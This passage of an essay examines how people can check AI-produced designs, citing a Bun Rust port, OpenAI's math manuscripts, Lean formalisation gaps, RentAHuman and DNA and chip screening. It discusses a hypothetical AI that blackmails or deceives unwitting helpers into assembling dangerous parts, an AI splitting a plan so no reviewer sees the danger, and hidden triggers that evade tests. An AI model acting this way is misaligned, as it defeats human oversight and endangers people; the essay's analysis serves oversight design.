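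Sumner relied on two kinds of check instead. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They were told to assume it was wrong, and they saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. They caught, for example, code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed memory that another part of the program was still using. Because the reviewers were copies of the same model as the author, they may have missed some of the same errors. The other check was Bun's existing test suite, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On one operating system it made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner made sure that the tests were running, tried some commands himself, and merged the code.

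He later counted 19 regressions, things that had worked before and then stopped working, and his team fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the instruction was removed too. In another, Claude had left in a temporary value that reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

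Nineteen faults is a small number for a change this large, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But the nineteen are only the faults that somebody noticed. By July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, apparently running on millions of devices.

The AI agents compiled, tested and committed the code themselves, so this was not a design-only arrangement. Sumner still decided whether to merge it, as an implementer would. No one could have read all the code in time, so he relied on the test results and his general knowledge of how the work had gone.

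### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

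The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mathematicians make similar errors, but they seldom publish hundreds of papers in one day.

Even specialists find these manuscripts slow to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and thought seven of them relevant. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians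 at a London meeting in late October complained of papers "almost impenetrable to human minds", in the words of Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

About 42% of the main results came with a formalisation in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. More than 200 results had none. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the model produces a convincing proof of something false.

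### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A Lean check is far more exact than a test suite. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code in every case, not only in the cases somebody tried. But Lean does not check whether the code describes the problem people care about. Four days after the October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

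The written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of the fact that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this gives −1, while the polynomial is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

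They found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. One step in OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. For another step, the paper and the code give different bounds and different arguments. Bastounis and his co-authors claim only that the Lean code does not guarantee that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a real solution. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

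Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities in such texts is harder in general than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so a mathematician can still compare one statement with its translation, and the comparison is usually much shorter than the proof.

The mismatch is like attaching computer-checked calculations for one bridge to the drawings of a slightly different one. Both bridges might be safe, but the fabricator works from the drawings, which the calculations don't cover.

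### Checking what one could not have produced

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could not safely check any AI output powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. He reasoned that its effects would unfold in a vast and partly unknown world before anyone could see whether they were good. The system would also understand that world better than its reviewers, who could not retrace all the possibilities it had considered. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this was probably wrong and too confident. He argued that checking is much easier than creating in almost every field of research and development. He also doubted that safety would depend on one decisive act rather than many smaller contributions.

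Proofs are the strongest support for Christiano's view. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Anyone can then rerun the check, even if they couldn't have found the proof. Checking is harder when a proof hasn't been formalised. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. A theorem also has no effects until somebody uses it, so proofs don't address Yudkowsky's worry about consequences.

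A circuit is harder to judge. An engineer can feed signals into Thompson's circuit and confirm in minutes that it tells them apart, which is far easier than designing it. But she will discover that it fails when the room warms up only if she thinks to change the temperature. The tests that chip makers run before manufacture cover the ways human designs usually fail, and an evolved circuit may fail in some other way.

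Checking a drug can take longer than creating it, as it has for rentosertib. Even so, running a trial takes less insight than finding a drug, and Christiano had in mind something closer to insight than to working hours. The trial is possible because doctors can start with a few dozen healthy volunteers and stop if something goes wrong. A plan that would change a whole economy at once cannot be tested on a small group first.

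Christiano is more convincing about designs that people can test in stages against an aim they can state. Most of what a town or a company would order from an optimiser is of this kind. Yudkowsky's claim concerns more extreme cases, and is strongest where an output can be tried only once or where the system has shaped it to pass the checks. The three examples provide little evidence about either situation, because all three allow people to try again and nobody has found a hidden purpose in any of them.

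### Working without an explanation

An engineer who cannot explain a design can still test it against a specification. If it passes n tests without a failure, she can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. A million passed tests with no failures therefore suggest fewer than three failures per million uses. If people use the product a billion times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures daily. The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which few test suites are. Presumably, for example, no test in Bun's suite needed more than 270,272 file names. The formula also does not cover a function that activates only on a secret trigger.

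She can also ask for a simpler design. The town might tell its optimiser to use only standard trusses, or to replace the motorised damper with a weight on springs, which has no software that could hide anything. The bridge would probably be heavier or more expensive as a result. Sumner did something similar when he had Claude copy the structure of the old code closely and leave style improvements for later, so that his team could still maintain it. But familiar code can mislead, and most of the regressions came from lines that looked just like the old ones.

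Another option is to limit where and how people use the design. Thompson's circuit would work in a room that stays within its 10°C range, and a footbridge can have a sign giving the maximum number of people allowed on it. Such limits protect only against conditions that somebody thought to measure, and someone has to keep enforcing them after the designers have finished. People can also loosen them, as happened with the limits on Boeing's MCAS during development.

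All these methods have trouble with behaviour that nobody specified. Suppose the specification for the damper says that the deck must move less than a centimetre. Software that achieves this but also sends data to a stranger still meets the specification. The town could add rules against sending data, wasting power and so on, but the list would never be complete. It would do better to specify the few things the damper is allowed to do, and to buy one with no radio or network connection. An inspector can check for a radio without understanding the code.

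### Guarantees about the world

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of formal verification. It is the founding thesis of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple objects to the usual tests of AI models, arguing that finding no problem in a limited set of questions gives little confidence about the others. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that covers every starting condition in a defined, possibly infinite family and puts an upper limit on the probability of harm in each.

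To obtain one, AI models would first help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise definition of "unsafe". Teams of people would audit both. An AI would then search for a proof that a proposed system stays within the limit, and a small, formally verified program would check the proof. Other AI tools would adapt the proposed system to make the proof easier to find. Nobody would have to understand the system or trust the AI that wrote the proof.

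Dalrymple mainly has in mind autonomous control systems, such as software that balances an electricity grid, but a finished design could come with the same kind of certificate. The footbridge's certificate might state that, with any crowd of up to 500 people and any wind below a certain speed, the yearly chance of the deck moving too far is less than one in a million. If the model of the crowd leaves out the sideways push of people walking, the bridge will still sway even if the proof is flawless.

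The error would then be in a document that people can read and reuse. If checking one bridge in full takes three weeks, and auditing a shared model of crowds, wind and steel takes 60 weeks, the audit saves time once the model is used for more than 20 bridges. That would shorten the queue for checking engineers considerably, although somebody would still have to confirm the conditions at each site. But one omission in the shared model would affect every bridge that relied on it.

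It is unsettled how strong the certificates would be. An early version of the thesis focused on strict upper limits on the probability of harm. The revised version also accepts estimates that become correct only as computation grows without bound, if their developers have trained them against attempts to make them fail. Such an estimate might be very useful, but it would not give a town a proof about its own bridge.

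A certificate also shows only that a design meets its written specification. If the corrupt official controls what counts as safe, he can get a certificate for his design too. Someone other than the customer therefore has to audit the specification. The auditor needs to understand what the bridge is for, but doesn't need to follow the proof.

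## Executors who see only their part of a plan

Whoever audits the footbridge's specification has to see all of it, but the people who build the bridge rarely see the whole specification. Usually they don't need to, since a welder can make a good joint without knowing the flood level. However, when each person sees only one part, a plan can do harm even if everyone acts honestly and does their job well.

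### A helper who doesn't know what he is making

Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). A hypothetical superintelligent AI has an internet connection but no robots. It designs molecules and orders them by email from commercial laboratories, which make and post them as they would for any customer. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to combine them. Neither the laboratories nor the helper understands the result, which the AI uses to build far more advanced machinery.

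Yudkowsky offered this as one conceivable route to show that a lack of hands would not hold back a very capable AI for long. He told a similar story in *AGI Ruin*. The scenario assumes the design works with little or no experiment, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary laboratory experience. Rentosertib's designers needed repeated rounds of testing, and the staff at Stepnogorsk needed years of work and help from the weapon's designers. The scenario's use of unwitting helpers is much more plausible, because people have used other people this way.

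During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. Many operators spent their shifts keeping the needles on dials within a set range, without knowing what the plant made. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a visiting colleague found staff storing uranium in a way that could have started a chain reaction, because the secrecy had kept them from knowing enough about the material. The army then let Feynman explain the risk to them.

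In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and he died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong said they believed they were taking part in a prank show, and that their recruiters had already paid them to play harmless tricks on strangers. Malaysian prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing. The prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against Aisyah and accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser offence, so no court finally decided whether the women's account was true. If it was, the recruiters described the whole task to them but lied about its purpose.

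### The Hyatt Regency walkways

A divided plan can fail even when nobody hides anything. At the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, two walkways hung one above the other over the lobby. The engineers' original drawings showed long steel rods running from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, with each walkway resting on its own nuts on those rods.

The fabricator found the long rods awkward and proposed two shorter sets, one running from the roof to the upper walkway on the fourth floor and the other from the upper walkway to the lower one. The total weight was unchanged, but the lower walkway now hung from the upper one. If each walkway puts a load P on a connection, the load on the fourth-floor connection rises from P to 2P.

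The US National Bureau of Standards investigated and found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load cut this to about 30%. The walkways fell on 17 July 1981, during a dance, and killed 114 people.

The fabricator took the engineers' drawing for a finished design of the connection, while the engineers expected the fabricator to design it. The engineering firm approved the revised drawings, but nobody recalculated the connection. The firm's engineer of record was responsible for the whole structure and could have done the calculation. He had access to every drawing but never checked how the change affected the connection.

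### How much of a plan is enough

The footbridge's motorised damper could fail in a similar way. Its motor steadies the deck by pushing against the deck's movement, but if the control software makes it push with the movement, the deck sways more and more. The fabricator is asked to build a light deck, the supplier to provide a strong motor, and a technician to load a file onto the controller. Each request is ordinary, and only someone who considers the deck, the motor and the software together would notice the danger.

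Suppose a plan has ten parts and a contractor sees k of them, chosen at random. If the danger comes from combining two particular parts, the chance that he sees both is k(k − 1) ÷ 90. If it comes from combining three, the chance that he sees all three is k(k − 1)(k − 2) ÷ 720.

| Parts the contractor sees | Chance of seeing a whole two-part danger | Chance of seeing a whole three-part danger |
|---|---|---|
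| 2 of 10 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 22% | 8% |
| 8 of 10 | 62% | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

A contractor who sees half the plan therefore has much less than a 50% chance of seeing the problem, and may not recognise it even then. In practice, contractors often receive related parts, which improves their chances, but someone dividing a plan to deceive them would keep those parts separate.

### What is known about AI agents that hire people

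RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. An agent posts a task or chooses a worker through a software interface. The platform holds the payment until the customer approves evidence that the work is done.

Most of the large figures come from the company. RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, which invested in the company. These figures don't show how many tasks people completed for AIs. Early on, the site displayed more than 160,000 sign-ups but only 81 AI agents posting work, Financial Express reported in *Beyond the bot*.

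Independent counts are much smaller. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties" that day, which is exactly the number of places for workers in those listings. One listing can ask hundreds of people to follow the same social media account. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar also write that 97% of the listings were at least partly filled, but their tables contradict this and put the share of places filled at 0.8%.

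About a third of the listings (99) came through the software interfaces rather than the website. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, since a person can use the same interfaces, but the pattern of posting is suggestive in some cases. One account, for example, posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set of listings from 31 May. Removing promotions and offers of service left 779 listings for tasks, of which 404 were already cancelled. Nearly half (48.5%) required action in the physical world. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the customer, and these came from 20 displayed names. The study covered advertisements, so its figures don't measure how much work people did. Two rival sites had one listing between them. RentHuman.com, a separate company with a similar name, had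 earned $92 in total by November, according to the page *RentHuman.com* on TrustMRR, a site that verifies revenue through a payment provider.

The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a gimmick and lists early tasks that included collecting a package and holding up a sign about having been paid by an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar found one request for photographs of a glacier with location data, and another for someone to hand an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. One automated system posted seven listings that asked workers to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address.

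Workers on RentAHuman see the task, the pay and the evidence they must supply, but they may not know who the customer is or what the customer will do with the result. In February, 300 of the 303 listings described the customer as human, including all 99 that came through the software interfaces. A worker who phoned the library could not reliably tell whether a person or a program wanted the answers, or why.

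Neither paper reports a harmful plan split into listings that each look harmless. Mehta and Deshkumar describe how such a plan could work, but most of the abuse they found was visible in a single listing, such as a request to impersonate someone in job interviews. They classified listings one at a time, so they could easily have missed a divided plan.

In the best-documented case of an AI hiring people, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay and legal protections. Andon Labs staff helped with permits. They also reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker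 For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it for months, until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory. An AI that assigns work may therefore also lose track of the whole plan.

### When a design-only system could divide a plan

Unlike Yudkowsky's AI and the agents on RentAHuman, a design-only system cannot contact people itself, so somebody else has to place the orders and hire the workers. If that person reads and understands the plan, at least one human knows what the parts do together.

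The system could still write the plan in a form that is easy to divide. Engineers often issue separate drawings to steelworkers and electricians, so a footbridge plan split into eight packages, each addressed to a different contractor, would look helpful rather than suspicious. This is dangerous if the town forwards the packages without reading them. It is nearly as dangerous if an operator reads them but cannot follow them. Sumner would have had the same problem with a million lines of code and no tests.

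Limiting the system's information helps a little, because the system then cannot predict which requests a supplier would find odd. But dividing the work by trade, as is usual, might still separate the dangerous parts, as it separated the engineer's work from the fabricator's in Kansas City.

A malicious operator has the whole design and can divide it among contractors without the system's help. He can give each contractor one part and a false explanation, much as the two women in Kuala Lumpur said their recruiters did. Only someone outside his control could then put the pieces together.

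Assembly offers some protection too. Steel sections on a riverbank soon look like a bridge, and the site manager can ask what they are for. The purpose of software and chemicals is much harder to see, even when they are complete.

### Letting somebody see the whole

The town can name one person as owner of the whole plan, responsible for understanding how its parts work together and for recalculating whenever a change affects the connections between them. Without that duty, she may approve a change without recalculating, as the Kansas City engineers did. The town could test how well she checks by planting an error, a kind of test that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends for research on human supervision of AI agents. Having one owner slows the work because changes have to wait for her. It is also a risk in a secret project because one person knows the whole plan,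 though even the Manhattan Project accepted that risk for Groves and a few others.

Contractors can catch more problems if the town tells them what their part is for. A motor supplier who knows that the motor will move a footbridge might ask who has checked the software. Explaining the purpose takes little time unless it leads to more questions, but it can reveal a project to competitors or landowners before the town is ready. It also depends on the customer being honest, so someone has to verify the stated purpose, as some suppliers do when they screen orders. That is harder when the customer is a program. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so it is unclear who the other party to the worker's contract is.

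A hazard analysis examines the assembled system. Checking every combination of parts quickly becomes impossible, since 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. In fault tree analysis, engineers instead start from an outcome they want to prevent, such as the deck shaking itself apart, and work back to the combinations that could cause it. Hazard analysis is probably the slowest remedy, because the team needs a nearly finished design and must revisit the analysis when the design changes. It also covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to include. Because the finished analysis lists ways to destroy the bridge, the town has to guard that list.

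Marketplaces would need something similar. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. More importantly, each rule checks a single listing, while *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters must judge combinations of harmless-looking steps. A platform would have to link all of a customer's tasks and sometimes delay them until it had seen enough of them to judge. Customers would lose some privacy, and a dishonest one could still spread the work over several accounts or sites.

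Workers also need a way to raise doubts with someone who can stop the job. Even a question from an outsider can be enough to prompt a review. In 1978, a student's question led the engineer William LeMessurier to recheck his design for the Citicorp Center, a skyscraper in New York. The builders had used bolts where he had specified welds, and he concluded that a severe storm could bring the tower down. Crews strengthened the joints at night, and the public did not learn the full story until 1995.

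Channels for raising doubts take time, because many doubts turn out to be mistaken and work may stop while someone checks. They also weaken secrecy, since a worker with a good question needs a real answer. An AI customer may make it harder to raise doubts. When the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers hesitated over a job delivering flowers and marketing material, the agent that had offered it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

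## DNA makers, chip foundries and contract manufacturers as gatekeepers

If the supplier of the footbridge's motor turns down the order, the town will probably buy a similar motor elsewhere. Some suppliers are much harder to replace. A gatekeeper is a supplier whose service a design needs and who can refuse to provide it. Synthetic DNA makers, chip foundries and contract manufacturers (which produce drugs, chemicals or machined parts to other firms' specifications) can all be gatekeepers. They all receive designs from others, but they learn very different things from them.

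| Supplier | What it receives | What it can infer | Whom it must know | When it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA maker | A sequence of letters | Whether the sequence resembles a known pathogen or toxin | Buyers covered by screening rules and, by custom, many others | Nobody can show a legitimate use for a flagged sequence |
| Chip foundry | A layout file | Whether it can make the chip, and roughly how powerful the chip will be | Designers of advanced chips, under US export rules | The layout breaks its manufacturing rules, or the order needs a licence that it lacks |
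| Contract manufacturer | A recipe, a molecule or a drawing | How to make the product, and sometimes what it is for | Buyers of listed substances, and many foreign buyers | The law forbids the sale, or the customer's story seems wrong |

### How DNA makers screen orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier as a string of the letters A, C, G and T and receive the DNA by post. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these suppliers "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".

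Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes the usual screening procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA linked to one of these, its staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many matches have an innocent explanation. For example, a vaccine laboratory has good reason to order part of a virus, and a reviewer can confirm that the laboratory exists and works on that virus.

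American companies began screening voluntarily after researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The companies and the government disagreed about how much to leave to software. Federal guidance in 2010 relied on the single closest match in a database. Members of the industry's consortium instead had a person review the full list of matches (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

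If a supplier receives 50,000 orders a month, its software flags 1% of them, and a reviewer spends half an hour on each flagged order, the reviews take 250 hours a month, which is more than one full-time reviewer can do. A rule that covers shorter orders could add considerably to this workload, because shorter stretches of DNA are more likely to match a hazardous sequence by coincidence. Reviewers may also come to expect a good explanation, since nearly every flagged customer has one.

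DNA makers have also had trouble measuring how much their screening misses. *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening*, from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, notes that they lack tools to evaluate it. In 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned sequences had exposed a weakness in screening software, which its developers then partly fixed.

DNA screening checks orders for danger, so it doesn't catch honest design errors. If an AI designs a gene for a protein that doesn't work, the supplier will still make the gene. But as well as hindering dishonest customers, screening can alert honest ones to a hazard they haven't noticed. For example, a researcher might order an AI-designed gene without realising that part of it resembles a toxin, and first learn of the resemblance when the supplier asks how she intends to use it.

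### What the American policy requires

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) It replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that framework let suppliers choose their own screening software and had them check each stretch of 200 nucleotides.

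The framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have had to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Ram pointed out that eleven days before that date, the government still had not published the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

NSTM-6 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will keep a public list of these suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

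To qualify under the new U.S. DNA screening policy, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit that wants Congress to go further, describes these requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

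NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. These tests should indicate the miss rate better than a supplier's own assurance. Screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier cannot ignore a flagged order to keep a customer.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A recipient of federal funding that violates the policy can lose that money immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories order. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government, because the policy ties payment decisions to compliance.

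The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, reports reactions from American researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the change, but expected it to create a great deal of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. He also worried that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers, each of which would see only a harmless part.

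### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A laboratory with one does not need the supplier that would otherwise have read the sequence, so the machine's manufacturer is the only company left to act as gatekeeper.

Earlier American guidance had manufacturers of DNA synthesizers do their screening mostly at the point of sale. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, they were to verify the buyer and the buyer's institution, track machines that changed hands, and sell the machines' special chemicals only to legitimate customers. The 2023 guidance also recommended checking sequences before a machine made them, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

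Under NSTM-6, a benchtop synthesiser must itself refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and it can work offline only to a limited extent, on conditions that NIST has verified. This is stronger than checking the buyer once, because a respectable university may buy the machine and an unvetted student may be using it ten years later.

The requirement applies only to new machines, so someone with access to an older one can avoid the check for as long as that machine works. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the many synthesisers already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

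Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that securing benchtop machines is necessary to their strategy. As far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

### Buyers without federal money

A privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual can still buy DNA in the United States from a supplier that does no screening. Suppliers with both publicly funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

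Two bills in Congress would cover DNA makers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, and set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill would apply to every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial tests. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

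Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged Congress to merge them. The group hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Support for a law requiring screening is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed a call for mandatory screening in June. Major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market.

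California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack, writing while it was still a bill, credited California for acting but thought a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law. American rules could spread faster than either. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for access to the American market may lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. Suppliers that don't seek American customers would not have this incentive.

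### What a foundry can tell from a layout

A chip foundry receives a file that describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry tests whether it can manufacture those shapes reliably, but these tests don't check what the chip is for.

An experienced engineer could make a reasonable guess at the type of chip. Large, regular blocks of memory are easy to recognise, and thousands of identical arithmetic units suggest a processor for AI. But working out in detail what billions of transistors do would be a long research project, and customers would object. Foundries make chips for competing companies, which send their designs on the understanding that the foundry will keep them secret and not study them.

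A hidden function would be very hard for a foundry to find. If it needs 10,000 transistors on a chip with 30 billion, it uses about one in every three million of them. The foundry also has no description of what the chip is supposed to do, so it cannot tell an unwanted circuit from a wanted one.

A simpler weakness led to new American rules. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry. Since 2020, US export rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

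TSMC had the layout all along. Its engineers could have seen from it that the chip was powerful, but not who would end up with it. The discovery came from the finished product, after the chips had left the foundry.

The Commerce Department published a due-diligence rule for foundries in January 2025 and placed Sophgo on its trade blacklist the same week. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre or later technology is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It then needs a licence to send the chip to many destinations, unless it has grounds to drop the presumption. For example, it can do so if the customer is a government-approved designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.

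The rule replaces the question of what the chip is for, which the foundry cannot answer, with two questions that somebody can. A transistor count is a crude measure of danger, but it is hard to argue with. The rule counts all the transistors in the finished package, so a designer cannot get below the limit by dividing one processor among several small chips.

Designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries received provisional trust under the foundry rule, but foundries had to collect and report information about them. As published, the rule ended this automatic trust on 13 April 2026, after which designers needed to have applied for approval. The Commerce Department left the rule in place when it announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of export limits issued the same week as the foundry rule.

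None of this would help with the footbridge. The damper's controller would run on a cheap chip made with older technology, which the rule doesn't cover. Even if the chip were advanced, the foundry would only have to establish who ordered it and how big it was.

### Which contract manufacturers must ask

Laws on contract manufacturing impose duties for particular substances, weapons and destinations. For other orders, custom mostly determines whether a manufacturer asks what the product is for.

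| Order | What the law requires of the seller or manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Restricted ingredients for explosives, in the EU | Ask business customers for their intended use, and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours |
| Listed ingredients for illegal drugs, in the US | Identify the buyer, and report unusual orders |
| A new drug ingredient that is on no list | Meet rules on quality and safety at work, with no general duty to question the purpose |
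| A machined part for a foreign customer | Get a licence if the part is on a control list, or if the exporter knows of certain forbidden uses |
| A machined part for a customer in the same country | Usually nothing, unless it is part of a weapon |

Lists of controlled chemicals won't include a new molecule designed by an AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly fills this gap by covering any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. A manufacturer who knowingly makes such a chemical is therefore breaking the law in countries that enforce the treaty. But the treaty doesn't require the manufacturer to question a customer who gives no cause for suspicion.

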